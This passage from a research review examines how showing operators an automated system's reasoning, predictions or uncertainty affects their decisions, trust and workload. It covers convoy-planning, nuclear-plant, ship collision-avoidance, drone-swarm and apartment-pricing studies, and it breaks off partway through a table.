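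Operators accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestion out of six with no explanation, 0.90 with the reasons, and 1.50 with the reasons and times. None of the differences was significant. As in the first experiment, the fullest display had the worst average, but here the evidence shows only that it was no better than the others.

The larger change was between the two experiments. Among operators who received no explanation, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 to about 1.00 when the map showed hazards on both routes, a very large difference of 1.35 standard deviations. Wright and colleagues take this as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent gives no reasons.

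However, operators in the second experiment also rejected three to four of the 12 correct suggestions, compared with about one in the first. The table below gives sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), both calculated from the group averages. The criterion is lower when people agree more readily.

| Experiment and message | Accepts right advice | Rejects wrong advice | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
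| First: suggestion only | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| First: reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| First: reason and time | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Second: suggestion only | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Second: reasons | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Second: reasons and times | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

These figures are rough because individuals differed so much, but they suggest that the fuller map made operators more willing to reject any suggestion without making them much better at recognising the wrong ones. Wright and colleagues partly agree. They say that hazards on the alternative route gave people more reasons to reject it, and that the low number of wrong acceptances is "not particularly informative on its own".

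The three groups in the second experiment averaged 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, only a little above the 12 that an operator would get by accepting every recommendation. Operators who saw reasons did significantly worse than the corresponding group in the first experiment, by about one standard deviation, and took around five seconds longer per decision. Wright and colleagues conclude that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from ambiguous explanations. The extra information did reduce wrong acceptances, but it increased another kind of error enough to cancel the benefit.

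The second experiment changed the map and the explanations together, so it can't show which change made the reasons less useful. Operators may have needed the reasons less because the map already displayed the hazards. They may also have struggled to combine several weighted hazards on two routes. Their longer decision times fit that difficulty, but they would also have taken longer because there was more to read.

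In the second experiment, explanations may also have been more useful to participants who were less prone to complacency. Before the missions, participants completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, which estimates this tendency. With no explanation, the more and less complacent halves rejected similar numbers of wrong suggestions. When RoboLeader gave reasons, the less complacent half rejected more of them than the other half, by 1.37 standard deviations with the reasons alone and 1.20 with the times added. But the test of whether the display changed the gap between the halves was not statistically significant, so this needs a larger study.

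### Workload ratings and eye measurements did not fully agree

Wright and colleagues had expected workload to rise with each addition. To test this, they had participants fill in the NASA-TLX after their missions and used an eye tracker to record pupil size and the number and length of fixations (the moments when the eye rests on one point). Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, though they also respond to light and to distance from the screen.

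Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, reported that self-rated workload fell slightly as the agent explained more, but physiological measures did not match that trend. They concluded that the ambiguous information in the fullest display increased effort.

The fuller statistics in the 2017 report make this disagreement look less important. In the first experiment, which used the same limited-information task, neither the overall workload ratings nor any of the eye measurements differed significantly between the displays, though only 12 people per group had complete eye data. The average effort rating was also slightly lower with the fullest display (72) than with no explanation (76), which does not fit the conclusion that the time stamp made people work harder.

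In the second experiment, overall workload ratings fell from 67.0 with no explanation to 62.8 with the reasons and 61.5 with the times added, but the differences were not significant. Average pupil diameter also fell, from 3.77 mm with no explanation to 3.43 mm with the reasons and 3.48 mm with the times added, and the drop when operators saw explanations of either kind was significant (p = .045, r = .40). Fixations did not differ reliably.

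A difference of a third of a millimetre in pupil size is weak evidence, because each person used only one display and pupil size varies between people. If the difference is real, explanations reduced mental effort. Neither experiment found that explanations significantly increased overall workload.

Showing times as well as reasons may have interfered with the operators' other work. In the second experiment, people who saw both spotted about 40 hostile targets on average, compared with 48 for people who saw only the reasons. The difference was just short of significance (p = .052, r = .25), and there was no such difference in the first experiment.

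### A squad robot: no added benefit from uncertainty

The convoy experiments tested the effect of showing operators a fact about the agent's evidence. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) instead tested the effect of showing predictions and uncertainty, on displays for monitoring a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Bhaskara reports that operators had better situation awareness when the display included the robot's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty.

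Adding uncertainty to the display brought no demonstrated gain in situation awareness, but this does not establish that it did harm. A benefit can stop being statistically significant even when the average barely changes. To show harm, the researchers would need to find that the fullest display was significantly worse than the next most detailed one. Workload and response time did not seem to change with the display, so there was again little sign that the operators had too much to read.

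Trust followed a similar pattern, rising when the display showed the robot's reasoning but not rising further when it added uncertainty. But in the first IMPACT experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. The operators had different tasks in the two experiments. An uncertainty note could help an IMPACT operator choose between plans, but it may be less useful to someone who is mainly monitoring a robot.

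### An earlier experiment in which performance fell

Bhaskara also lists a 2015 experiment by Wright, Chen, Barnes and Boyce among those in which additional information made performance worse. The extra information may have overwhelmed the operators, but their workload and response time again did not seem to change. The content of the added information may have mattered more than the amount.

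## Licensed operators in nuclear control rooms and on ships

Most participants in the experiments so far have been students. They can learn the rules of a simulated task in an hour or two, but a control-room operator has spent years learning how a plant behaves, and a ship's officer has spent years learning how other ships behave. Someone with that experience may need fewer explanations, or may make better use of them.

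Research on how much to automate has relied on students too. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues included non-students. The review found that as automation takes over more of a task, people become less aware of the situation and cope worse when the automation fails. Yet *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2002 simulator experiment in which licensed nuclear operators had better situation awareness when automation carried out more of a procedure. The result was borderline (p = .05) and does not overturn the review, but it is a good reason to test displays on the people who will use them.

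### Showing the automatic devices inside a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices that act without a command from the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning describe five kinds:

- Interlocks block certain actions in situations where safety is critical.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as power level, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its set operating values.
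- Protections keep it within the values set for safety.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

An interlock can mislead an operator who cannot see it working. If a valve stays shut when the operator tries to open it, the valve may have jammed, or an interlock may be holding it closed because opening it would be dangerous. An operator who assumes a fault might try to force open a valve that should stay shut.

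Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant's operation. In two of the experiments, the interface showed crews what all five kinds of device were doing. The results of both appeared to confirm that this transparency improves human performance. They concluded that it may be a powerful way to offset the harm that hidden automation does at the level of individual components.

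The crews may have needed less explanation than the students in IMPACT. An interlock follows a fixed rule, which a licensed operator has probably learned in training. Seeing that the interlock is active may therefore be enough for the operator to work out why the valve will not open.

### The benefit did not recur when automation ran the procedures

In the remaining experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out the operating procedures itself, while crews followed its work on dedicated displays. The improvement in performance did not recur, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to such agents.

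The result is hard to interpret because the kind of automation and its presentation on the screen changed together. An interlock affects one part of the plant and either blocks an action or allows it. Automation that runs a procedure takes a long series of actions in different places, so the operator needs to know which step it has reached, what it is waiting for and what it will do next. This gives the operator more information to follow, which may be of little use while everything goes well.

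The dedicated displays could have caused trouble themselves, because an operator who reads about the agent in one place and about the pumps and valves in another has to connect the two. To find out which change mattered, researchers could show the procedure automation's current step beside the equipment it is operating in one condition and on a separate display in another, and do the same with the interlocks. Until someone runs such a test, the problems attributed to information about agents could be due to the separate displays.

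*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, suggests that showing operators the inner workings of automation may sometimes overload them and distract them from their main tasks. It cites as evidence a 2009 experiment in HAMMLAB, a simulator laboratory in Halden, Norway. The 2009 experiment is probably the one with procedure automation, since the report refers readers to the 2019 article for it and its automation also ran the plant.

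Details of the 2009 experiment in the 2018 presentation suggest other explanations. The automation brought the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. The operators were not used to automation that controlled a whole plant, so they may have needed more practice to use its displays well. The researchers also varied the staffing of several reactor units, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, which would have made a modest benefit from transparency hard to detect.

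The crews may also have had little room to improve. Researchers searching the 2009 data found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of what the automation was doing. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the drop in performance they had expected from so much automation had not occurred. If the crews were already keeping up, a more detailed display could not have helped them much.

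The claim about overload goes further than the 2019 article's result, which is that the benefit did not appear. The displays may have distracted the crews, but it is equally possible that the crews ignored them or did not need them.

### When hiding the automation is reasonable

Skraaning and colleagues point out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In human factors, it means that the operator can see into the automation. In fields such as remote control, it means that the operator can see through the automation, as if working directly on the task. A surgeon's remote instrument would be transparent in this second sense if the surgeon forgot it was there. In the rest of this report, the word has the first sense.

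Their main example of hidden automation going wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. The company expected MCAS to work unnoticed and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving from older models. In two fatal crashes, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, and the pilots fought a system they had no means of understanding.

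Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automatic functions may not need a display. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip, and they see little reason to show drivers how it does so. They suggest that MCAS might also have been safe to hide if, among other changes, it had required several sensors to agree. By this reasoning, designers can hide a function if operators will not have to step in when it fails. But Boeing believed this was true of MCAS, so a designer's confidence is not enough. Skraaning and colleagues want such decisions tested in realistic conditions with people at the controls.

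Some of what an operator needs to know can be explained before the task instead of on the live screen. MCAS was missing from the manual as well as from the cockpit, and a pilot who had read about it would at least have had a name for what was happening. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) provides some experimental support for explaining automation beforehand. In a simplified task, participants had to avoid collisions between ships with help from an imperfect decision aid. They followed its advice more and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the task the aid took into account. An explanation given in advance takes up no time during the task, but it can't show what the system is doing at a particular moment.

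Skraaning and colleagues propose a "translucent box" for automation too complex to explain in full, such as a neural network. It gives operators a simplified rationale for what the automation does. This is a compromise between the usual choices of a glass box, which lets operators understand the inner workings in depth, and a black box, which hides them. Skraaning and colleagues had found no established method for designing a translucent box, and they leave open how a regulator would check that operators understood enough.

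The nuclear researchers are also sceptical of the military work on the SAT model. They too complain that the levels cover different information in different interfaces. They report that performance and trust sometimes improved with more transparency, that the evidence on workload was mostly weak, and that the few gains in situation awareness were small. They conclude that the evidence is not yet enough to base designs on. This is a fair objection to using the SAT model as a design guide. It matters less for the individual IMPACT experiments, where students made better decisions with a particular display, because that result doesn't depend on how the designers labelled the levels.

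### Deciding what a ship should show its supervisor

Shipping offers a better-documented design process. Engineers are developing systems that steer ships around one another, with a person on board or on shore who can take over. The collision regulations (COLREGs) determine which ship must give way and which must "stand on", or keep its course and speed. The supervisor needs to know whether the system has interpreted the encounter correctly and what it is about to do.

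Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the ship classification company DNV, began by studying how navigators avoid collisions themselves. His dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators. He combined these with the regulations, written procedures and case studies to list the goals, decisions and tasks involved (van de Merwe, 2023, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*). From this list he worked out what a supervisor would need to know about a system that took over the job.

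In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues warn that showing all the information about a system at once would probably overburden the supervisor, while showing isolated items might not explain the system's reasoning. They therefore divided the information into three layers on a radar screen.

| Layer | What it adds to the screen |
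|---|---|
| Decisions and planned actions | The planned track for three steps of six minutes each, a label such as "GW" for "give way", and the current and next actions, including speed |
| Analysis | Colours for the ships that matter most, the type of encounter, the directions in which the ship can manoeuvre, and the factors behind its choice of safe speed |
| Input | An identifier and initial classification for every ship detected, and the condition of the sensors |

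The system detects ships, then analyses the risk, then chooses a manoeuvre. The layers present these steps in reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues put the system's decision in the basic layer because they reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all. In their example, this layer shows that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way. A supervisor who doubts the turn can use the next layer to see which ship the system has identified as the threat, and the last layer to check whether it has failed to detect another ship.

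Working navigators checked both the traffic situations and the display. A navigator with five years' experience created 70 situations in a desktop simulator, and two others spent a day and a half judging whether they were realistic. In a second workshop, two navigators talked through five situations with the layers on the screen. The researchers asked them to explain how the system would solve each one, rather than how they would solve it themselves, then revised the display based on their comments. The question was a useful check because experienced navigators can often see a good manoeuvre without consulting the system, so they might otherwise have praised the display without reading it closely.

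The situations were simpler than real traffic. The ship was never in conflict with more than one other ship at a time, and there was no bad weather or equipment failure. In "high complexity" situations, obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres, whereas in "low complexity" ones the ship could turn in any direction.

### Navigators understood more but needed longer

In the main experiment of *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. They used two levels of traffic complexity and four levels of transparency. The transparency levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input.

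Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload, much as van de Merwe's earlier review of 17 studies had suggested. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions, a delay that would not have been visible from workload ratings alone.

Complex traffic reduced navigators' situation awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension at every level of transparency. The exception was on questions about level 2 situation awareness, which here meant comprehending the system's reasoning. Transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on these questions, and navigators could understand why the system had chosen a manoeuvre even when obstacles limited its choices.

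Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying these results where time is short. The delay matters less when the system shows its plan early. The planned track in their design extends 18 minutes ahead, which leaves plenty of time for reading in open water. If another ship turned unexpectedly at close range, a supervisor would have much less time to read but might most want to know what the system has detected.

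The navigators in this experiment interpreted the system's plans, whereas the IMPACT students had to choose between plans, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether professionals benefit more from transparency than students do. Workload did not rise significantly with added detail in either group. The navigators' delay is closer to the result of the second IMPACT experiment, which also found a delay, than to that of the first.

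Van de Merwe also notes, following Endsley, that transparency does little for a supervisor who has no way to control the system. For example, an officer who understands that the system is about to make a bad turn also needs a way to stop it.

### Predictions were popular, but some officers became passive

Another Norwegian group tested students and professionals in a ship simulator. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, added layers of labels, diagrams and simulations to show what a collision-avoidance system was doing and why. They measured situation awareness with SAGAT's mid-simulation questions and asked participants how satisfied they were.

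Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. Madsen's presentation on his work, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), also calls the system's projection the most important element and reports better performance with the layers. The preference makes sense because a navigator's job is largely to judge where ships will be in several minutes. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, so participants' preference for predictions does not show that they perceived or understood the current situation better.

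Madsen and colleagues also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. Holding back is harmful if the system is wrong, but it may be right if the system is handling the encounter well and intervening would confuse other ships. As with proper use and correct rejection in the IMPACT experiments, we need to know how often officers held back in each case before calling the tendency automation bias.

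### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparing it with another

A designer can also save the operator reading time by explaining less. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that compares the proposed manoeuvre with the ship's original route and with one other option, such as a turn to port, and gives a single reason for each comparison.

The collision-avoidance system scores every possible trajectory τ on several objectives, including collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs and departure from the planned course. It adds these costs together and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total, written τ*. To explain why it did not choose another trajectory, τ′, the software calculates the difference on each objective f:

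difference = f(τ*) − f(τ′)

It then shows the objective with the most negative difference, where the proposed manoeuvre has the greatest advantage. The figures below are invented.

| Objective | Proposed turn (τ*) | Original route (τ′) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | −38 |
| Breach of collision rules | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Departure from planned course | 6 | 0 | +6 |
| Total cost | 8 | 50 | −42 |

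In this case, the software would choose collision risk. An officer can't interpret a collision-risk score of 40, so the display shows how far apart the ships would pass.

This method keeps the text short, but it can only produce reasons in favour of the system's proposal. The software draws only on the objectives on which the proposed manoeuvre does better, so the explanation in this example would never include the longer course. The officer can still see each option's course and speed in a table above the explanation, which may be enough for a simple detour. When several ships are involved and the compromise is less obvious, leaving out the disadvantages could make a doubtful manoeuvre look better than it is.

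Jose and colleagues showed the display to four experienced officers, who watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the system's proposal in each. The officers generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to decide, perhaps because it lacked the electronic charts and radar plotting tools they would normally have. The study did not test a version of the display without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved the officers' decisions. Jose and colleagues also warn that novelty may have raised the ratings.

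They also report that the explanations increased workload, but they base this on a question about how the explanations affected the officers' ability to react quickly, which is not quite the same as workload. If the result is instead taken to be about speed, it agrees with the experiment on 34 navigators, who took longer when they could see the system's reasoning but did not have a higher workload.

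The officers' comments suggest that the extra reading is more worthwhile in complicated encounters than in simple ones. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter, with a single oncoming ship, because the planned trajectory was clear enough. Another thought they could help in complex situations with several ships and might even shorten reaction times. An experienced officer can work out the reasons for a routine manoeuvre, unlike an IMPACT student who saw only the basic plan, so a display designed for novices may give that officer a lot of unnecessary text.

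In the encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers declined the system's proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that departed from the collision rules. The simulated ships always held their courses, and the system could not negotiate with them. The display could show why the system ranked its proposal above the alternatives it had calculated, but what the officers wanted to do was not among those alternatives.

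## Robot swarms: showing every member or the group as a whole

Unlike a ship's collision-avoidance system, a robot swarm has no single plan to explain, because each of its many simple robots reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, and the group's behaviour emerges from those reactions. The most literal way to make a swarm transparent is therefore to draw every robot and its current state. This works for a few robots, but with hundreds the operator has to work out what the group is about to do from a crowd of moving dots.

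A designer can instead show only calculated facts about the group, such as how many robots support each option. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, compared the two approaches on the same task.

### Finding the best site with 800 drones

One operator supervised four groups, or collectives, of 200 simulated drones each. Every collective had a hub and searched for targets within 500 metres of it. The targets had values from 67 to 100. The operator had to help each collective move its hub to the most valuable target in range, then do the same from the hub's new location. The operator also had to keep two collectives from moving to the same target.

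The drones chose a target much as honeybees choose a nest. A drone that found a target returned to the hub, reported the target's value and tried to recruit others. The collective committed to a target when 30% of its members (60 drones) favoured it, and moved there when support reached 50%. The operator could influence this process with three commands. "Investigate", which the operator could repeat, made ten uncommitted drones favour a target. "Abandon" made the collective ignore a target. "Decide" sent the collective to a target at once if 30% of the drones already supported it.

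Roundtree's team tested two decision models. With the consensus model, the collectives could reach a decision without help, and the software corrected for a bias towards targets near the hub. With the baseline model, the drones searched for and assessed targets, but the operator had to build support for one target and make the final choice.

The individual display showed all 800 drones on a map, coloured yellow if they were uncommitted, green if they favoured a target, and blue if they were committed or moving to it. The abstract display showed hubs and targets without the individual drones. Each hub was a box with four quarters, one per drone state, and a quarter grew brighter as more drones entered that state. Each target was a square with a green half showing its value and a blue half showing its support. On both displays, the operator could click on a hub or target to open a window with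 exact figures.

The analysis covered 28 people at Oregon State University, who used the individual display, and 28 at Vanderbilt University, who used the abstract one. Everyone worked with both decision models. Once a minute, the experimenters asked a question to test situation awareness, such as which collectives were investigating Target 3 or whether support for Target 1 would decrease. The task continued while people answered, unlike in the SAGAT method.

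### The abstract display led to better decisions

| Measure (average) | Consensus model, individual display | Consensus model, abstract display | Baseline model, individual display | Baseline model, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best target | 75% | 88% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose the best target, hard decisions | 66% | 81% | 61% | 88% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
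| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% | 68% | 87% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 62 | 57 | 60 | 51 |
| "Investigate" commands per decision | 2.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| "Decide" commands per decision | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of screen covered during a question | 30.3% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 31.7% |

Under either decision model, operators chose the best target significantly more often using the abstract display than using the individual one. The difference was clearest on hard decisions, where the valuable targets were far from the hub. But the mistakes were usually small. Under the consensus model, the chosen targets had an average value of 92 with the abstract display and 90 with the individual one, a difference that was not significant.

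The largest gap was in situation awareness. With the consensus model, it was about 1.6 standard deviations, calculated from the group averages. Overall workload was significantly lower with the abstract display only when operators used the baseline model.

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same displays, also simulated the consensus model without an operator. In that simulation, the collectives chose the best target about 74% of the time and took 4.8 minutes per decision. Adding an operator who could see every drone on the individual display made decisions half a minute faster but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, whereas an operator with the abstract display improved it by about 14 points.

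Roundtree and colleagues conclude that no single combination of model and display was best. The abstract display gave the fastest decisions with the consensus model, and the most accurate decisions and lowest workload with the baseline model. The individual display with the consensus model had the least clutter and needed the fewest "decide" commands. The fastest and most accurate combinations used different decision models, but both used the abstract display. With either model, the abstract display did better than the individual display on accuracy, average decision time and situation awareness.

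The comparison has weaknesses. The groups came from different universities, and the people with the abstract display also worked with a third decision model, which gave them extra practice. The baseline model always came last, so practice may also explain some of its accuracy. The tests on accuracy and decision time treated 672 decisions as independent although only 56 people made them, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The evidence for the gap in situation awareness is stronger, because that test used one score per person and the gap was large.

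### Why the individual display looked more usable

Roundtree and colleagues judged the individual display more usable, based largely on clutter and on what operators clicked rather than on a questionnaire such as the System Usability Scale.

The researchers measured clutter as the share of the screen that objects covered. All 800 drones covered 51,200 pixels, while a single target window covered 32,922, so two open windows counted as more clutter than all the drones. The measure excludes the number of objects and whether they move, which is probably what makes a swarm hard to read. The difference was only about one percentage point, and the researchers had to assume a screen size for the people with the abstract display.

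Users' own ratings differed from these results. With the consensus model, those with the abstract display rated their understanding of the collectives higher (5.8 against 4.9 out of 7) and found the "abandon" command more effective (6.2 against 4.8). But they also reported significantly more mental demand with the consensus model, and significantly more frustration with the baseline model, than users of the other display. The paper's discussion nevertheless says the abstract display was less frustrating.

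One strength of the individual display was that drones favouring a target formed visible streams between it and the hub, which may have drawn the operator's attention to that target. Operators with the abstract display lacked this cue. With the consensus model, they kept the window for the eventually chosen target open for 31% of the decision time, against 22% with the individual display, apparently because the brightness of a coloured square was too vague and they wanted the number.

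Sixteen of the 24 awareness questions depended on figures in the windows, so people who kept the windows open had an advantage. The questions were about collectives and targets, which the abstract display was designed to show. A question about what one particular drone was doing would have favoured the map.

### Less detail and more abstraction are different things

A designer can simplify a picture of a swarm either by leaving out some robots, which reduces the amount of detail, or by replacing the robots with a calculated description of the group, which raises the level of abstraction. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) tested both in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, where people watched a swarm and predicted its future state. One display showed the position and heading of every robot, another showed the swarm's average position and an ellipse around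 it, and two others showed only selected "leader" robots.

As Roundtree and colleagues describe the results, people predicted the swarm's position and shape most accurately with the full drawing and the ellipse, and less accurately with the displays of leaders. A few robots are a poor guide to where the rest are, whereas an ellipse shows the whole group's location and spread. The ellipse also takes only a few numbers to describe, which makes it useful when the swarm has little bandwidth to report back.

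People also make errors when they summarise a drawing by eye. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019), which used triangles to represent robots, cites an earlier finding that a swarm's apparent heading biased people's judgements of its centre. A computer can calculate the centre exactly and mark it on the screen.

In the task with 800 drones, the operator mostly needed to know how much support a target had. Suppose that 40 of a collective's 200 drones favour Target 7. Two "investigate" commands would bring the total to 60, and the operator could then issue "decide". On the map, the operator would have to estimate the initial support from the number of green dots bound for Target 7, while the abstract display would show it as 20%. Although the abstract display had far less detail about individual drones, it separated two states that the map did not. Committed and moving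 drones were both blue on the map but appeared in separate quarters of the hub icon.

Showing more detail about individual robots can help too. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which communication delays made a swarm harder to control. When the display also showed each robot's predicted position 20 seconds ahead, operators did as well as those who had no delay.

This distinction makes the results of the vehicle experiments harder to interpret. The bar graphs in the Australian task showed operators more of the Recommender's reasoning, but also spared them from doing arithmetic. The graphs may have helped as much by presenting information in a better form as by adding more of it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects because it changed both at once.

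### What a summary conceals

A summary discards differences between members, and sometimes the operator needs to know about one of those differences. If one drone out of 200 gets stuck 400 metres from the others, the collective's average position moves by only two metres, and that drone accounts for only half a percent of a brightness scale for the whole collective. The operator would be unlikely to notice the stuck drone on the abstract display, though a single stationary dot among 800 could also be easy to miss on the map.

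In the 2020 study, a few drones sometimes failed to move with their hub. Drones received commands only inside the hub, so these lost drones did not receive the command to abandon a target and could continue to explore it. The window then showed some support for a target that should have had none. Roundtree and colleagues think this led operators to repeat the "abandon" command, although sending it once was enough. The number was correct, but operators could not tell from it whether a few drones were lost or the command had failed.

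The researchers suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator abandons a target, or removing lost drones from the map after a while. Either change would stop the pointless commands by hiding the fault. They also suggest stating how many drones are lost, which seems better because it tells the operator that the collective has shrunk. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* notes that robots may leave a mission because they fail, and that such changes can shift workload abruptly.

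A summary can also leave out information that the task requires. The blue half of a target's icon showed the level of support from the collective that favoured it most, but not which collective that was or whether a second one was close behind. The operator needed this information to keep two collectives from moving to the same target, and had to open a window to get it. An operator who relies on such a summary, like someone reading a coding agent's summary of its own work, depends on someone else's choice of what to include.

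Two studies with tablet interfaces show why the states of individual robots can still matter. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), which had 31 participants, the screen marked each robot as active, dead or trapped. Operators had to find and free the trapped robots, which they could not have identified from an average. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), operators guided a swarm towards a target and marked hazards that the robots had no information about. The average position of the active robots proved a useful measure of performance, but calculating it requires tracking which robots are still active.

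A designer could combine the two levels by summarizing the group and drawing only the robots that have failed or strayed. The operator could also switch between levels. The search system in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) allows this, with a map of all the drones and a separate mode for a single drone.

### How far the result extends

Whether it is better to show every robot or an abstract view of the swarm depends on the task. Roundtree and colleagues cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. Abstract displays worked less well than drawings of every robot when operators had to steer a swarm toward or away from a place, but as well or better when people had to perceive a group's structure or when bandwidth varied. Steering may depend on where the outermost robots are, and an abstract display can make their positions less clear.

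People are also good at recognising some group behaviours by watching the individual robots. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested whether people could recognise three behaviours against background noise: gathering at one point, moving together as a flock, and spreading out. Participants recognised all three well, and gathering most easily. An operator who only needs to know which of these a swarm is doing may gain little from a calculated summary.

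The newer studies do not repeat the 2020 comparison, and some use swarms too small to test it. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) simulated ten robots, partly to keep the swarm "visually manageable for participants". An operator can view ten individual robots with little effort. Roundtree and colleagues expect that any benefit from watching individual drones may disappear in collectives of more than 10,000, but they tested only one size, so their experiment cannot show where between ten and 800 robots a summary becomes the better choice.

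## Prediction tools that show their exact weights and scores

Some prediction tools are simple enough to show in full, unlike a drone swarm, whose display has to leave something out because nobody can follow 800 drones at once. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. A screen that lists the weights shows the whole model, and the user can check the output with a calculator. If seeing all of a system's workings helps people rely on it sensibly, the benefit should appear with these tools.

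*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

### A price formula that fits on one line

The simpler version of the model had two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

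The table works through the formula for a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet, first with one bathroom and then with three.

| | One bathroom | Three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms × $350,000 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Square feet × $1,000 | $726,000 | $726,000 |
| Fixed adjustment | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| Predicted price | $816,000 | $1,516,000 |

The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment as a test case. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, but two more bathrooms in the same space are unlikely to raise the price by $700,000. A user who can see the weights can work out where the error comes from, while one who sees only the $1.5 million prediction has to sense that it is too high.

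The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Two groups used the two-input model, one with the weights visible and one with them hidden. Another two did the same with an eight-input model, which added inputs such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions agreed on all but one of the test apartments, so the four groups with a model differed almost entirely in how the screen presented it.

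Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then worked through twelve more without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced both far too high.

### People understood the short formula but did not use it better

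Participants who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's output, but this did not improve their own price estimates. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who used the eight-input model with its weights hidden (p = .5). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions for these apartments were more accurate on average than the participants' estimates.

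Participants who could see the model's two weights reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not rely on it more, however, and confidence did not differ significantly in the second experiment.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input model with visible weights were the worst at guessing its output. Their own estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions and the least accurate. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, but it appeared in both experiments.

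Showing the weights also made participants less likely to correct the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. Their estimates stayed closer to it than when the weights were hidden (p = .003). The apartment was invented, so it had no real sale price, but participants who had no model gave lower estimates than any of the groups that had one.

The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. The two-input model valued it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. Seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people moved away from its prediction, although people who saw them ended up further from the sale price. People without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one.

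| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
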